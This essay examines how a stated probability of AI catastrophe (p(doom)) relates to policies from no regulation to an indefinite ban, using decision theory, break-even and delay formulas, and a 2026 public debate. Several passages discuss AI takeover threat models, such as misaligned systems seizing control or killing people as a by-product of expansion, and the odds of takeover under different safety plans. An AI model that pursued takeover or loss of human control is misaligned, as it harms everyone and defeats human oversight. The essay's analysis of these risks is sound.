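# What Policies a Stated Probability of AI Catastrophe Commits Someone To

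## What people mean by a probability of AI catastrophe, and the policies in dispute

AI researchers, executives and commentators often state a single probability that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, such as losing control of the world to AI. People in the field call this number p(doom), and a plainer name is a stated estimate.

Such numbers stayed mostly among specialists until September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right. In the reply, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn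 AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. According to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, he called the risk from present models low but worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

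Neither post proposed a law. The journalist Emily Forlini complained in *an ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that Coxon named no project to shut down and no legislation to pass, and that he mainly urged fellow researchers to call for different conditions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that to people outside the laboratories, the number sounded as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. People asked why the companies were racing at all.

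The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was calling senators to a briefing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wanted the companies to stop work on one type of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a milder proposal in Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*. He wanted the companies to be more open and to be punished when they break the law.

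People who give higher probabilities of catastrophe do not always support stricter policies. Newport doubts that agents of this type can become superintelligent on their own, but wants work on them stopped because of the lesser harms they can do. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% and works at a company that builds the technology. Some of these people may be confused, but it may also be that someone's choice of policy depends much less on their probability of catastrophe than it seems to.

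### What the number measures

A stated estimate is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person expects an event given what they know. It cannot be a frequency like an insurer's rate of house fires, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Someone who says 10 percent means roughly that the catastrophe would surprise them as much as drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten.

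There is no standard method for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains that each person makes their own judgment about how soon powerful AI will come, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, gives a figure himself but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). People also disagree about whether guesses this loose should guide policy.

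The rules of probability require each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, even if they are loose estimates. Anyone who gives 22 percent to an AI takeover must give at least 22 percent to any broader event that includes an AI takeover. The rules don't require different people to agree, and two people with different evidence can reasonably give different probabilities to the same event.

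### One person, several numbers

That example comes from the real case of Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome. Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, answered that the question has many versions, and gave a number for each of several. He separated dying from having a bad future, and among bad futures he singled out AI takeover, in which AI systems govern the world and neither share human values nor care much about helping people. A takeover in this sense does not have to kill anyone.

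| Event | Christiano's probability | What makes it up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: humans build AI systems that take over; 7%: those systems do not take over, but build smarter AI, and a takeover comes later |
| Most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of a takeover; 9%: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years | 46% | 22%: takeover; 9%: mass death without a takeover; 15%: other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

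"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half. The last row is smaller than a simple sum would give because the rows overlap. The 22 percent for takeover already includes the 11 percent for deaths in a takeover, so only the other 9 percent is added. Christiano said to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent another.

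If someone had asked Christiano in 2023 for his p(doom), he could have answered 15, 20, 22 or 46 percent without changing his mind about anything. The choice matters when other people quote him. Grey and Segerie list his 46 percent alongside other people's figures, including 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, which makes Christiano look at least twice as worried as Hinton. But Axios reports Hinton's figure as a chance of human extinction. The closest figure in Christiano's breakdown is the 20 percent for most humans dying, and using it removes most of the gap.

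Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* explains why an AI takeover might not cause human extinction. If AI systems held all the power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But systems misaligned enough to take over might still care about people a little, or expect some other party to reward them for sparing people. On the other hand, killing large numbers of people might make a takeover easier. How far someone's probability of extinction falls below their probability of takeover depends on how they weigh these considerations.

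The broadest definitions of catastrophe also depend on a value judgement. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining such a catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On an account like this, it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings, including AIs, replace humans and their lives go well. Many people would call the same outcome doom. Two people could therefore agree on everything that will happen and still state different probabilities of catastrophe.

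Permanence is also hard to judge. Greaves observes that nobody just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could be certain it would last. A reader replying to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* makes a similar objection to the 46 percent, arguing that the breakdown has no category for a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years and then ends. The reader considers this clearly not a good future, but not an irreversibly ruined one either.

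### When, and on what assumption

Estimates also differ in the period they cover. Hubinger's decade began in September 2026. Christiano's ten years begin whenever powerful AI exists, so if that happens in 2045, they run to 2055. A commenter comparing published figures in *Existential risk from AI survey results* repeatedly had to add such qualifications. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate stopped at 2070 and covered one type of scenario, while Toby Ord's covered a hundred years and included a substantial chance that AI of the relevant level comes late.

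The difference that matters most for policy is whether the number assumes that anyone builds the AI in question. Leaving aside catastrophes that happen without it,

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(AI built by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given that it is built).

Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, both put the probability of extinction within a decade at 10 percent. Anna is sure that superintelligence will arrive in that time and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Ben thinks it has only a 20 percent chance of arriving, but a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. In deciding whether a company should build it, Ben would therefore be considering a 50 percent risk of extinction, compared with Anna's 10 percent.

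Christiano made both conditional and unconditional statements in September 2026. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Someone could accept this conditional statement and still think catastrophe unlikely, if they expected the alignment work to succeed or people to delay building superintelligence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) also quotes him as seeing, unconditionally, a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

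A stated probability of catastrophe can also be conditional on policy. When the host of a debate on banning superintelligence asked for p(doom), the physicist Max Tegmark gave his answer on the condition that AI continues to have no equivalent of the FDA, the agency that must approve medicines before Americans can buy them. His opponent, the policy writer Dean Ball, said he suspected that no major company would release a model that looked capable of overthrowing the US government (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*). Much of the exchange is about how companies behave when nobody forces them to be careful, though part of it is about machines.

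In reply to a reader of his 2023 post, Christiano guessed that the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build would be about 50 percent with no effort to avoid it, and 15 percent with the efforts he actually expected. He added that the meaning of "no effort" matters a great deal, and that the idea may not be fully coherent, since companies would take some care for commercial reasons.

The conditional risk of a policy is the probability of catastrophe if that policy is followed. A person's overall estimate is an average of these conditional risks, weighted by how likely they think each policy is. Someone might therefore give a low estimate because they expect strict regulation and think it will work. It would be a mistake to cite that estimate as a reason against strict regulation, and an easy one to make if people publish only the average.

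### The policies

The proposals in the debate run from leaving AI alone to forbidding it. In rough order of severity:

1. No special rules. AI companies answer to the same laws on negligence, fraud and computer crime as everybody else. If Ball is right about what companies would refuse to release, this protects people better than it sounds.
2. More safety spending. Companies or governments pay for more research on alignment, security and the monitoring of AI systems, and nobody has to stop building anything.
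3. Testing and disclosure duties. Developers must let outsiders examine their models and must publish what they know about the dangers. Gaydio cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release; a legal duty would take that choice away. The strict version is Tegmark's FDA, an agency that can refuse approval.
4. Pacing. Work on more capable systems continues, but more slowly, for instance under a cap on the computing power that goes into training them.
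5. A conditional pause. Developers commit to halt work on more capable AI if some condition is met. The condition can be a danger sign in the models, or it can be that rivals halt too. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing. As Futurism reported, the company thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and admitted that this would be hard to enforce, since a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.
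6. An immediate pause. The halt starts now, whatever rivals do, and lasts for a set time or until somebody meets a stated standard of safety.
7. An indefinite ban. The halt has no end date. An essay from January 2026, Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, on the ground that other measures may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

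The order is rough because the policies differ in scope as well as length. Newport wants an immediate stop, but only to a narrow class of agents, and thinks it would cost the companies almost no revenue. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's chatbots legal. A pause that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe could become a permanent ban if nobody ever does.

A more severe policy does not necessarily remove more risk. According to Coxon, as summarised in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his colleagues see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. If they are right, a company that halts alone sacrifices a great deal and may do little for anyone's safety. A treaty that also binds the competitor is a different policy with a different conditional risk, even if both are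 called a "pause".

### Weighing the outcomes

To choose on the basis of probabilities, a person also needs a way to compare how good or bad the possible outcomes are. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying 100 dollars, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of 10 dollars.

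For AI, the hard part is valuing the outcomes, especially deciding whose lives to count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction would be a disaster for about eight billion people, and a delay in which some of them die of diseases AI might have cured would be a smaller loss of the same kind.

On an impersonal view, people who may or may not come to exist also matter. The loss from extinction then includes every life that would have followed, possibly over a very long time. Greaves notes that even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction could therefore plausibly have a very high expected value.

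Someone who states a probability of 1, 10 or 46 percent might favour any of the seven policies above. Which combinations of probability and policy can one person hold without contradiction?

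## What coherence requires: the steps from a probability to a choice

An air passenger who learns that a flight has a one-in-ten chance of crashing will refuse to board. A patient who would otherwise die within weeks may accept an operation with the same chance of killing them. Both choices make sense because refusing means near-certain death for the patient but only a missed trip for the passenger.

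A probability of AI catastrophe needs similar additions before it supports any policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that a 10 percent chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society. People who agree on that can still disagree about whether to ban AI, slow it down or spend more on making it safe.

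### Probabilities and values

Decision theory studies how beliefs and desires should combine in a choice. The statistician Leonard Savage published its best-known result in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage described a choice in terms of acts, states of the world that the chooser cannot control, and an outcome for each act in each state. He then proposed axioms for preferences among acts. One forbids circular preferences. Another, the sure-thing principle, lets people ignore any state in which the acts they are comparing lead to the same outcome.

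Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all his axioms chooses as if they assigned one set of probabilities to the possible states of the world and a numerical value to each outcome, and always preferred the act with the highest expected value.

The zero point and unit of these values are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Only the relative sizes of the differences between the values affect the choice.

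The usual argument for obeying such axioms is that people who break them can lose out by their own standards. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and could end up with what they started with, minus the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, says in his Arbital introduction *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that there are excellent reasons, besides academic habit and convenience, why good reasoning about a messy world should have such neat mathematical properties.

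In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of deciding whether to spend a year on a boat that has a 50 percent chance of being seaworthy. She values the year at 200 if the boat is seaworthy and at 20 if it is not, and she values a year at home at 100. The boat's expected value is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should go. Someone who agrees with her about the boat but values a year at home at 120 should stay. Coherence does not determine which of them values home correctly. In Thoma's words, expected utility theory "merely rules out certain combinations of preferences".

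Savage's theory has a limitation that matters for AI. It assumes that the chooser's act does not change the probabilities of the states. That works for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. It works badly for a smoker deciding whether to quit, since the smoker cares about living long and smoking makes a long life less likely. To apply Savage's theory, the smoker would have to redescribe the states, for instance as different ways their body might react to smoking. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this in 1965 by using the probability of each outcome given the act. Catastrophe from AI resembles the smoker's lifespan, because policies are supposed to change its probability. In Jeffrey's version of expected value,

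value of a policy = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the policy × value of the outcome).

The formula contains the conditional risk of each policy. It does not contain anyone's overall p(doom).

Philosophers disagree about how to read "given the policy". Jeffrey measured an act by its news value, or how welcome it would be to learn that someone had performed it. News that America and China had signed a treaty to halt AI would be welcome partly because governments capable of signing it would probably handle AI better in other ways. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20 percent without a treaty and 10 percent with one, but attributes half of the difference to the better governments. By that estimate, the treaty itself lowers the risk only from 20 to 15 percent. Anyone judging what the treaty would achieve should use this 5-point causal effect rather than the full 10-point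 difference.

### Building or never building

The simplest choice is between building advanced AI and never building it. Since the zero point is arbitrary, let catastrophe have a value of 0. Let V be the value of a good outcome with AI, B the value of life in a world that never builds it, and p the probability of catastrophe if people do build it. Building then has an expected value of (1 − p)V, and never building has a value of B. Building is better when

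p < 1 − B/V.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. Someone who thinks life without AI would be 95 percent as good as a good outcome with it has a break-even risk of 5 percent. Someone who thinks it would be half as good has a break-even risk of 50 percent. If both think building AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the first should oppose building it and the second should support it.

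For the air passenger, B is almost as large as V, because staying at home is nearly as good as a safe trip, while for the dying patient B is close to 0. Whether AI is more like the flight or the operation depends on how good a future without AI would be, including any wars, pandemics and medical advances. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed figures for B and V that make the break-even risk very high for people now alive.

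People can estimate their own ratio using a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. If the traveller finds a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up their scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Someone applying this method to AI would ask what chance of catastrophe would make the gamble on AI exactly as good as a future without AI. If their answer is 5 percent, B/V is 0.95.

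Many people will have no settled answer, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires a preference between every pair of options. If someone can say only that their break-even risk lies between 2 and 30 percent, estimating the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent does not determine whether they should want AI built.

Anyone who thinks a good outcome with AI would be better than life without it has a break-even risk above zero, so they should accept some risk of catastrophe if it is small enough. Even people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars will cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Those who would accept no risk from AI must either think a good outcome would be no better than life without AI, or reject expected value in favour of a more cautious rule.

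### Paying for a delay

Many of the policies in dispute postpone AI without giving it up for good. Let p0 be the risk if people build now, p1 the risk if they build after a delay, and c the cost of delay. Building now has a value of (1 − p0)V. Waiting has a value of (1 − p1)(V − c), because a world that waits and survives gets the good outcome minus the cost. Rearranging the two expressions, the delay is worthwhile when

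c/V < (p0 − p1)/(1 − p1).

In the formula, delay reduces the value of only the good outcome, because late cures and late growth harm only people who would have survived to enjoy them. If delay reduced the value of the catastrophic outcome by the same amount, the limit would be p0 − p1, which is a little stricter. The formula leaves out the extra years everyone would have before a postponed catastrophe, and counting them would favour delay.

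Three hypothetical people considering the same delay might have these views:

| Person | Risk without the delay | Risk after the delay | Highest acceptable cost, as a share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| David | 20% | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| Emma | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Carla's limit is 0.10/0.90. If the delay reduces V by 2 percent, Carla should support it and David should oppose it, and neither is making a mistake. Arguing about the 20 percent would not bring them closer, since they already agree on it. They disagree about tractability, so the relevant evidence is about what a delay achieves.

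If the loss from the delay is only 1 percent of V, Emma should support it too. David should still oppose it, although he thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely as she does.

For someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive, and counts them equally, losing 2 percent of V is as bad as shutting 160 million of them out of the good outcome. If someone's V includes a million years of later generations, losing one year of that future means losing about a millionth of V.

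The risk without the delay, p0, limits how much anyone should give up for the delay. Even a delay that removed all of the risk would be worth only p0 times V, so Emma should never give up more than 2 percent of V, however effective she thinks the delay would be.

### One number from several policies

David and Carla stated their risks on the assumption that nobody delays, whereas an overall estimate averages over the policies a person expects. Suppose Fiona thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent if it is careful and 35 percent if it is careless, so her overall estimate is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 35 = 20 percent. George's overall estimate is also 20 percent, because he puts the risk at 20 percent in either case.

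Fiona should be willing to give up as much as 32 percent of V to turn a careless world into a careful one, while George should give up nothing. If Fiona becomes 90 percent sure that the world will be careful, her estimate falls to 8 percent, although she has not changed her mind about how dangerous the technology is.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover under different plans. He puts it at 7 percent under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled advance to more capable AI. The plans in between rely on a lead of one to three years secured by the US government, a lead of two to nine months that one company might have, or a small team with limited computing power inside a company. He puts the risk at 75 percent under Plan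 E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated safety effort.

Greenblatt's single p(doom) for takeover could fall almost anywhere between 7 and 75 percent, depending on how likely he thought each plan was. If takeover has a value of 0 and the plans cause the whole difference, moving from Plan E to Plan A would be worth up to 73 percent of V. The second assumption is probably too generous, because a world that can cooperate for ten years is likely to have other advantages, such as the governments that sign the treaty.

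### Yudkowsky's case against p(doom)

Yudkowsky defends expected utility, but he would like people to stop exchanging p(doom)s. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons. The first is that the useful probability is conditional on what people do. The second, which Fiona and George illustrate, is that people with the same p(doom) may have completely different models of what will happen.

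Yudkowsky also objects that these estimates are very rough, and he thinks that forcing intuitions into numbers may damage a person's thinking, so he avoids doing it himself. He adds that most people lack even elementary training in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen. Finally, he thinks people have come to treat p(doom) as a marker of identity, like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without social pressure.

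He proposes asking people to name the minimum policy they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter, who believes that nobody can make superintelligence reliably safe, gave an answer that depends on the cost of training AI that matches humans. Someone reading only the commenter's probability of catastrophe would not have learned this. If such AI requires systems far larger than today's, the commenter wants a permanent global halt that China and the United States enforce jointly. If a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough, the commenter thinks there may be no sufficient policy.

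Other people in the thread found the question confusing. One asked whether it meant the policy of the United Nations, American regulators, or twenty people at each of the top twenty laboratories. Another complained that it treats prevention as all or nothing, when every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted that probability at 50 percent, 1 percent or zero. Someone compared this to being asked how to fix a door and replying that a new hinge has only a certain probability of fixing it. The response was that doors are much easier than the future, and that nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years, though people could have discussed which policies favoured peace.

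One participant tried to fix the question by asking what policy, once adopted, would mean that preventing extinction from AI was no longer close to civilisation's top priority.

Some participants defended P(doom). One commenter who works on preventing AI takeover called the probability of takeover a perfectly reasonable thing to ask about, and thought it would be crazy never to give an overall figure. But this commenter most values conditional probabilities: the probability of a bad outcome given certain facts about the AI systems and a certain strategy for dealing with them. Another participant argued that numbers are clear and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent.

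A sceptic answered with an analogy. If two people each say that their numbers average seven, they may think they agree, even though the two sets have nothing in common. Before the exchange, they were at least aware that they knew nothing about each other's numbers.

The sceptic is right about a single estimate, but the analogy doesn't count against conditional estimates, which show where two people with the same average disagree. Yudkowsky's question is also incomplete, because he asks which policy would be enough, and a policy can be enough without being worth adopting. One person in the thread would restrict everyone to computers with about 512 kilobytes of memory, as part of a programme against existential risk. That might well prevent superintelligence, but many people who agreed that it would work would still reject it.

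To decide whether to support a policy, a person needs to estimate the risk without it, the risk with it, and its cost. Three estimates are harder to convey than one number, and one commenter noted that p(doom) spread partly because it fits into tweets and party conversations.

### One percent a year

One rule from forum arguments about pauses includes all of this: slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts the probability of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. This threshold implies that a year's delay loses about 1 percent of V, which is reasonable on a person-affecting view. A little under 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, and if AI would have saved all those people, a year's delay loses about that share of the good outcome. Survivors also wait longer for cures and higher incomes, which brings the loss closer to 1 percent. On an impersonal view that includes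 a million years of later generations, a reduction of about 0.0001 percentage points would justify the same delay.

Someone who follows the rule waits as long as each further year lowers the risk by more than one percentage point, and then builds. If three years of waiting would lower the risk from 20 to 9 percent and a fourth would lower it only to 8.5, they wait three years and take the 9 percent risk once. Critics object that anyone who followed the rule consistently would accept a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, or 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99^100). They are right only if the danger continues after the first success, for example because each new generation of AI carries a separate risk.

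The rule is wrong for a different reason, because it requires the same reduction in risk however likely catastrophe is. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and a year's delay would lower it to 49.1. The rule excludes the delay because it removes only 0.9 points. But by the delay formula, the year is worthwhile if it loses less than 0.009/0.509, or about 1.8 percent, of V, and it loses only 1 percent. At a risk of 90 percent, a reduction of about 0.1 points would be enough to justify the delay. The more likely catastrophe is, the less value a delay loses in expectation, because people are less likely to live to enjoy the benefits it postpones.

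The rule can also give different answers for long and short pauses. Suppose a ten-year pause would lower the risk by eight points, five of them in the first year. The average is 0.8 points a year, so the pause as a whole fails the rule, but its first year passes easily. Someone who accepts the rule should oppose the ten-year pause and support a one-year pause, so a question about whether they support a pause needs to specify its length.

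### Combinations that contradict each other

On its own, a stated estimate is compatible with almost any policy, because it may already assume that people adopt that policy. Contradictions appear when people add what they believe about conditional risks and costs. Each of these combinations is incoherent for someone who goes by expected value:

- Putting the risk at 10 percent without some measure, believing that the measure would halve it at a cost of 1 percent of V, and opposing the measure because it costs too much. Halving the risk would be worth up to 5.3 percent of V. The person may have another reason to object, for instance that the measure would help a reckless rival. In that case they don't really believe that it would halve the risk.
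- Putting the risk at 2 percent without a delay, and supporting a delay that costs 5 percent of V because of the risk it removes.
- Putting the risk of building AI at 20 percent, believing that life without AI would be nine-tenths as good as a good outcome with it, and still preferring to build AI rather than never build it. The break-even risk here is 10 percent.
- Believing that catastrophe is equally likely whatever governments do, and supporting a costly pause on the ground that it would make people safer.
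- Stating an overall estimate of 20 percent, but putting the risk at 5 percent under every policy that has any chance of happening. An average cannot be higher than everything that goes into it.
- Thinking that a licensing agency and a ban would both bring the risk down to 5 percent and that the ban would cost more, and preferring the ban. People who hold these views may want the ban for some benefit they haven't mentioned, such as protecting jobs. If so, they should subtract that benefit from its cost.

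In each case the person has to give up at least one of the beliefs or change the policy, and coherence does not determine which. Someone who thinks a cheap measure would halve a 10 percent risk, but doesn't support it, can start supporting it or decide on reflection that it would reduce the risk by much less.

### What a policy shows about values

If we know someone's conditional risks, we can roughly infer their values from the policies they support. Suppose Carla supports a delay that she thinks would lower the risk from 20 to 10 percent. She must think that delaying means giving up less than 11.1 percent of V. Suppose she would also rather build now than accept a longer delay that she thinks would lower the risk to 8 percent. Then she must think the longer delay means giving up more than 13 percent of V.

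Preferring to build AI rather than never build it implies a belief that B/V is below 1 − p. Someone who puts the risk at 30 percent and wants AI built must think that life without it would be less than 70 percent as good as a good outcome with it. They might be surprised to learn that they believe this, and might then change their policy or their estimate.

Inferring someone's probabilities from the policies they support is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that in Jeffrey's theory the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that differ even on which of two events is more likely. A person who opposes every restriction on AI may think catastrophe very unlikely, or may think it likely and the restrictions useless. Thoma points out that any inference from choices to beliefs and desires also assumes that people's choices mostly reflect their preferences. That assumption fits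 poorly when a campaigner asks for a six-month pause because a longer one has no chance of passing.

The inference also requires knowing which options someone actually has. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". If that meant losing everything, and if he were choosing between AI and a world that never builds it, his decision to build it would imply a B/V below 0.75. But Amodei controls only one of several companies. If the others would build advanced AI without him, a world without it is not among his options, and we can't infer from his choice how he values B.

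## The view that even a small probability calls for stopping

By the break-even formula, someone who would refuse to build advanced AI at a 1 percent risk of catastrophe must think life without it would be at least 99 percent as good as a good outcome with it. Few opponents of AI argue this way. They point instead to the size of the future that extinction would destroy, or to the standards that other industries have to meet. They also object that nobody agreed to the gamble, or that a sensible gambler never stakes everything. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a ban because they don't think the probability is small.

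These arguments need different premises, and they don't all support the same policy.

### The size of the loss

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites his 2003 argument that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays to technology can be best if they lower existential risk.

If humanity could last a billion years, each worth the same, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, though nobody proposes a delay that long.

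In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument against people who want to hurry. They respond to the complaint that every year of delay puts another galaxy out of humanity's reach by pointing out that extinction could lose all the galaxies. They want developers to go slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example under 0.001 percent per century. That limit is a tenth of Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which Thorstad (2022) reports in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* as one in ten thousand over the next century.

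The argument doesn't lead to a fixed threshold, though. With a billion years at stake, one more year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion, whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.001 percent. If the risk were 5 percent and no further work could lower it, waiting longer would gain nothing, and the choice would be between building at that risk and never building. Anyone who thinks that humanity needs advanced AI to settle other galaxies should expect to lose far more than 5 percent of the future's value by never building it. So the size of the loss is a reason for a long pause, but it is a reason for a permanent ban only if a future without AI would be nearly as good.

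The main premise is that possible people count as much as actual ones, no matter how far in the future they live. The mathematician Olle Häggström has some sympathy with this premise but no longer relies on it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he calls arguing about people a million years from now an impractical detour when AI threatens to kill everyone by 2030.

### If the danger never ends

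The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that future people count and that expected value is the right standard. He still thinks that high estimates of risk weaken the case for reducing it. In his simplest model every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

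The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

Suppose people can lower this century's risk by a fraction f but can't change the risk in later centuries. Surviving this century is worth v/r, counting the century itself and what can be expected to follow. The chance of surviving rises by f × r, so the improvement is worth f × r × v/r, which equals f × v and doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20 percent risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, the same as halving a 2 percent risk.

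If people who survive this century face the same risk in every later century, lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 percent removes a twentieth of it, so the reduction is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years. The same percentage point would be worth ten million years if a billion safe years followed this century.

Even if the future improves, a higher estimate of risk makes reducing that risk less valuable. If the value of each century grows linearly, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only half as much when it is 20 percent.

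A sharp fall in danger, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, can rescue the argument. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century from then on, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 percent, it is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the figure drops to a tenth of a century.

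Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. He thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser is too vague. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six and attributes almost none of it to nature. Thorstad thinks the best argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic one, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology.

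In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period. But many people who fear superintelligence also expect that a successful one would protect humanity from wars, pandemics and further AI systems. If they are right, his objection is much weaker in the case of AI. Humanity would also need AI to become safe, and every century without it would carry all the other risks. Someone who defends the size-of-loss argument this way should therefore want a temporary delay, not a permanent one.

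### Is this Pascal's wager?

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should worship God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs the trouble. Critics accuse people worried about AI of the same mistake, since multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value can justify almost anything. In Häggström's example, some estimates of how many people could live in the future are so large that a one in 10^30 chance of extinction means trillions of expected deaths. Someone who took this literally could never cross a street, because even that might start a chain of events leading to global catastrophe.

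The usual reply is that 10 percent is not a tiny probability. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. This is right about the probability of catastrophe, but the calculation includes two other probabilities that may be tiny. One is the amount by which an action reduces the risk. A treaty that lowers the risk from 20 to 10 percent makes a large difference, while a donation might lower it by one in a billion. The other is the chance that humanity will have an immense future at all, which shrinks as early extinction becomes more likely. A critic of the billion-year calculation may have this second probability in mind.

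Among people now alive, ten percentage points of extinction risk amount to 800 million expected deaths, a figure that doesn't depend on exotic reasoning about the immense future. Smaller probabilities are harder to judge. A one in a million chance that an AI model kills everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks this figure deserves serious weight, but he won't call releasing the model forbidden on that basis alone.

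### What other industries may do

Campaigners for a pause often argue from consistency. They say that no government would let an airline or a chemical company keep operating if it admitted to a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in a city, and that AI companies put every city at risk.

Häggström describes a similar case in which a taxi driver comes to a bridge that is starting to lift and offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family.

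But the airline passenger would gain only five minutes. Governments also weigh benefits when they regulate, and they allow nuclear power stations and medicines with dangerous side effects. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as die from all causes in sixteen months. An AI that ended disease and ageing could make up for that, which no airline could do. The argument therefore depends on the premise that AI's additional benefits over other industries don't justify its additional dangers, which is what the two sides disagree about.

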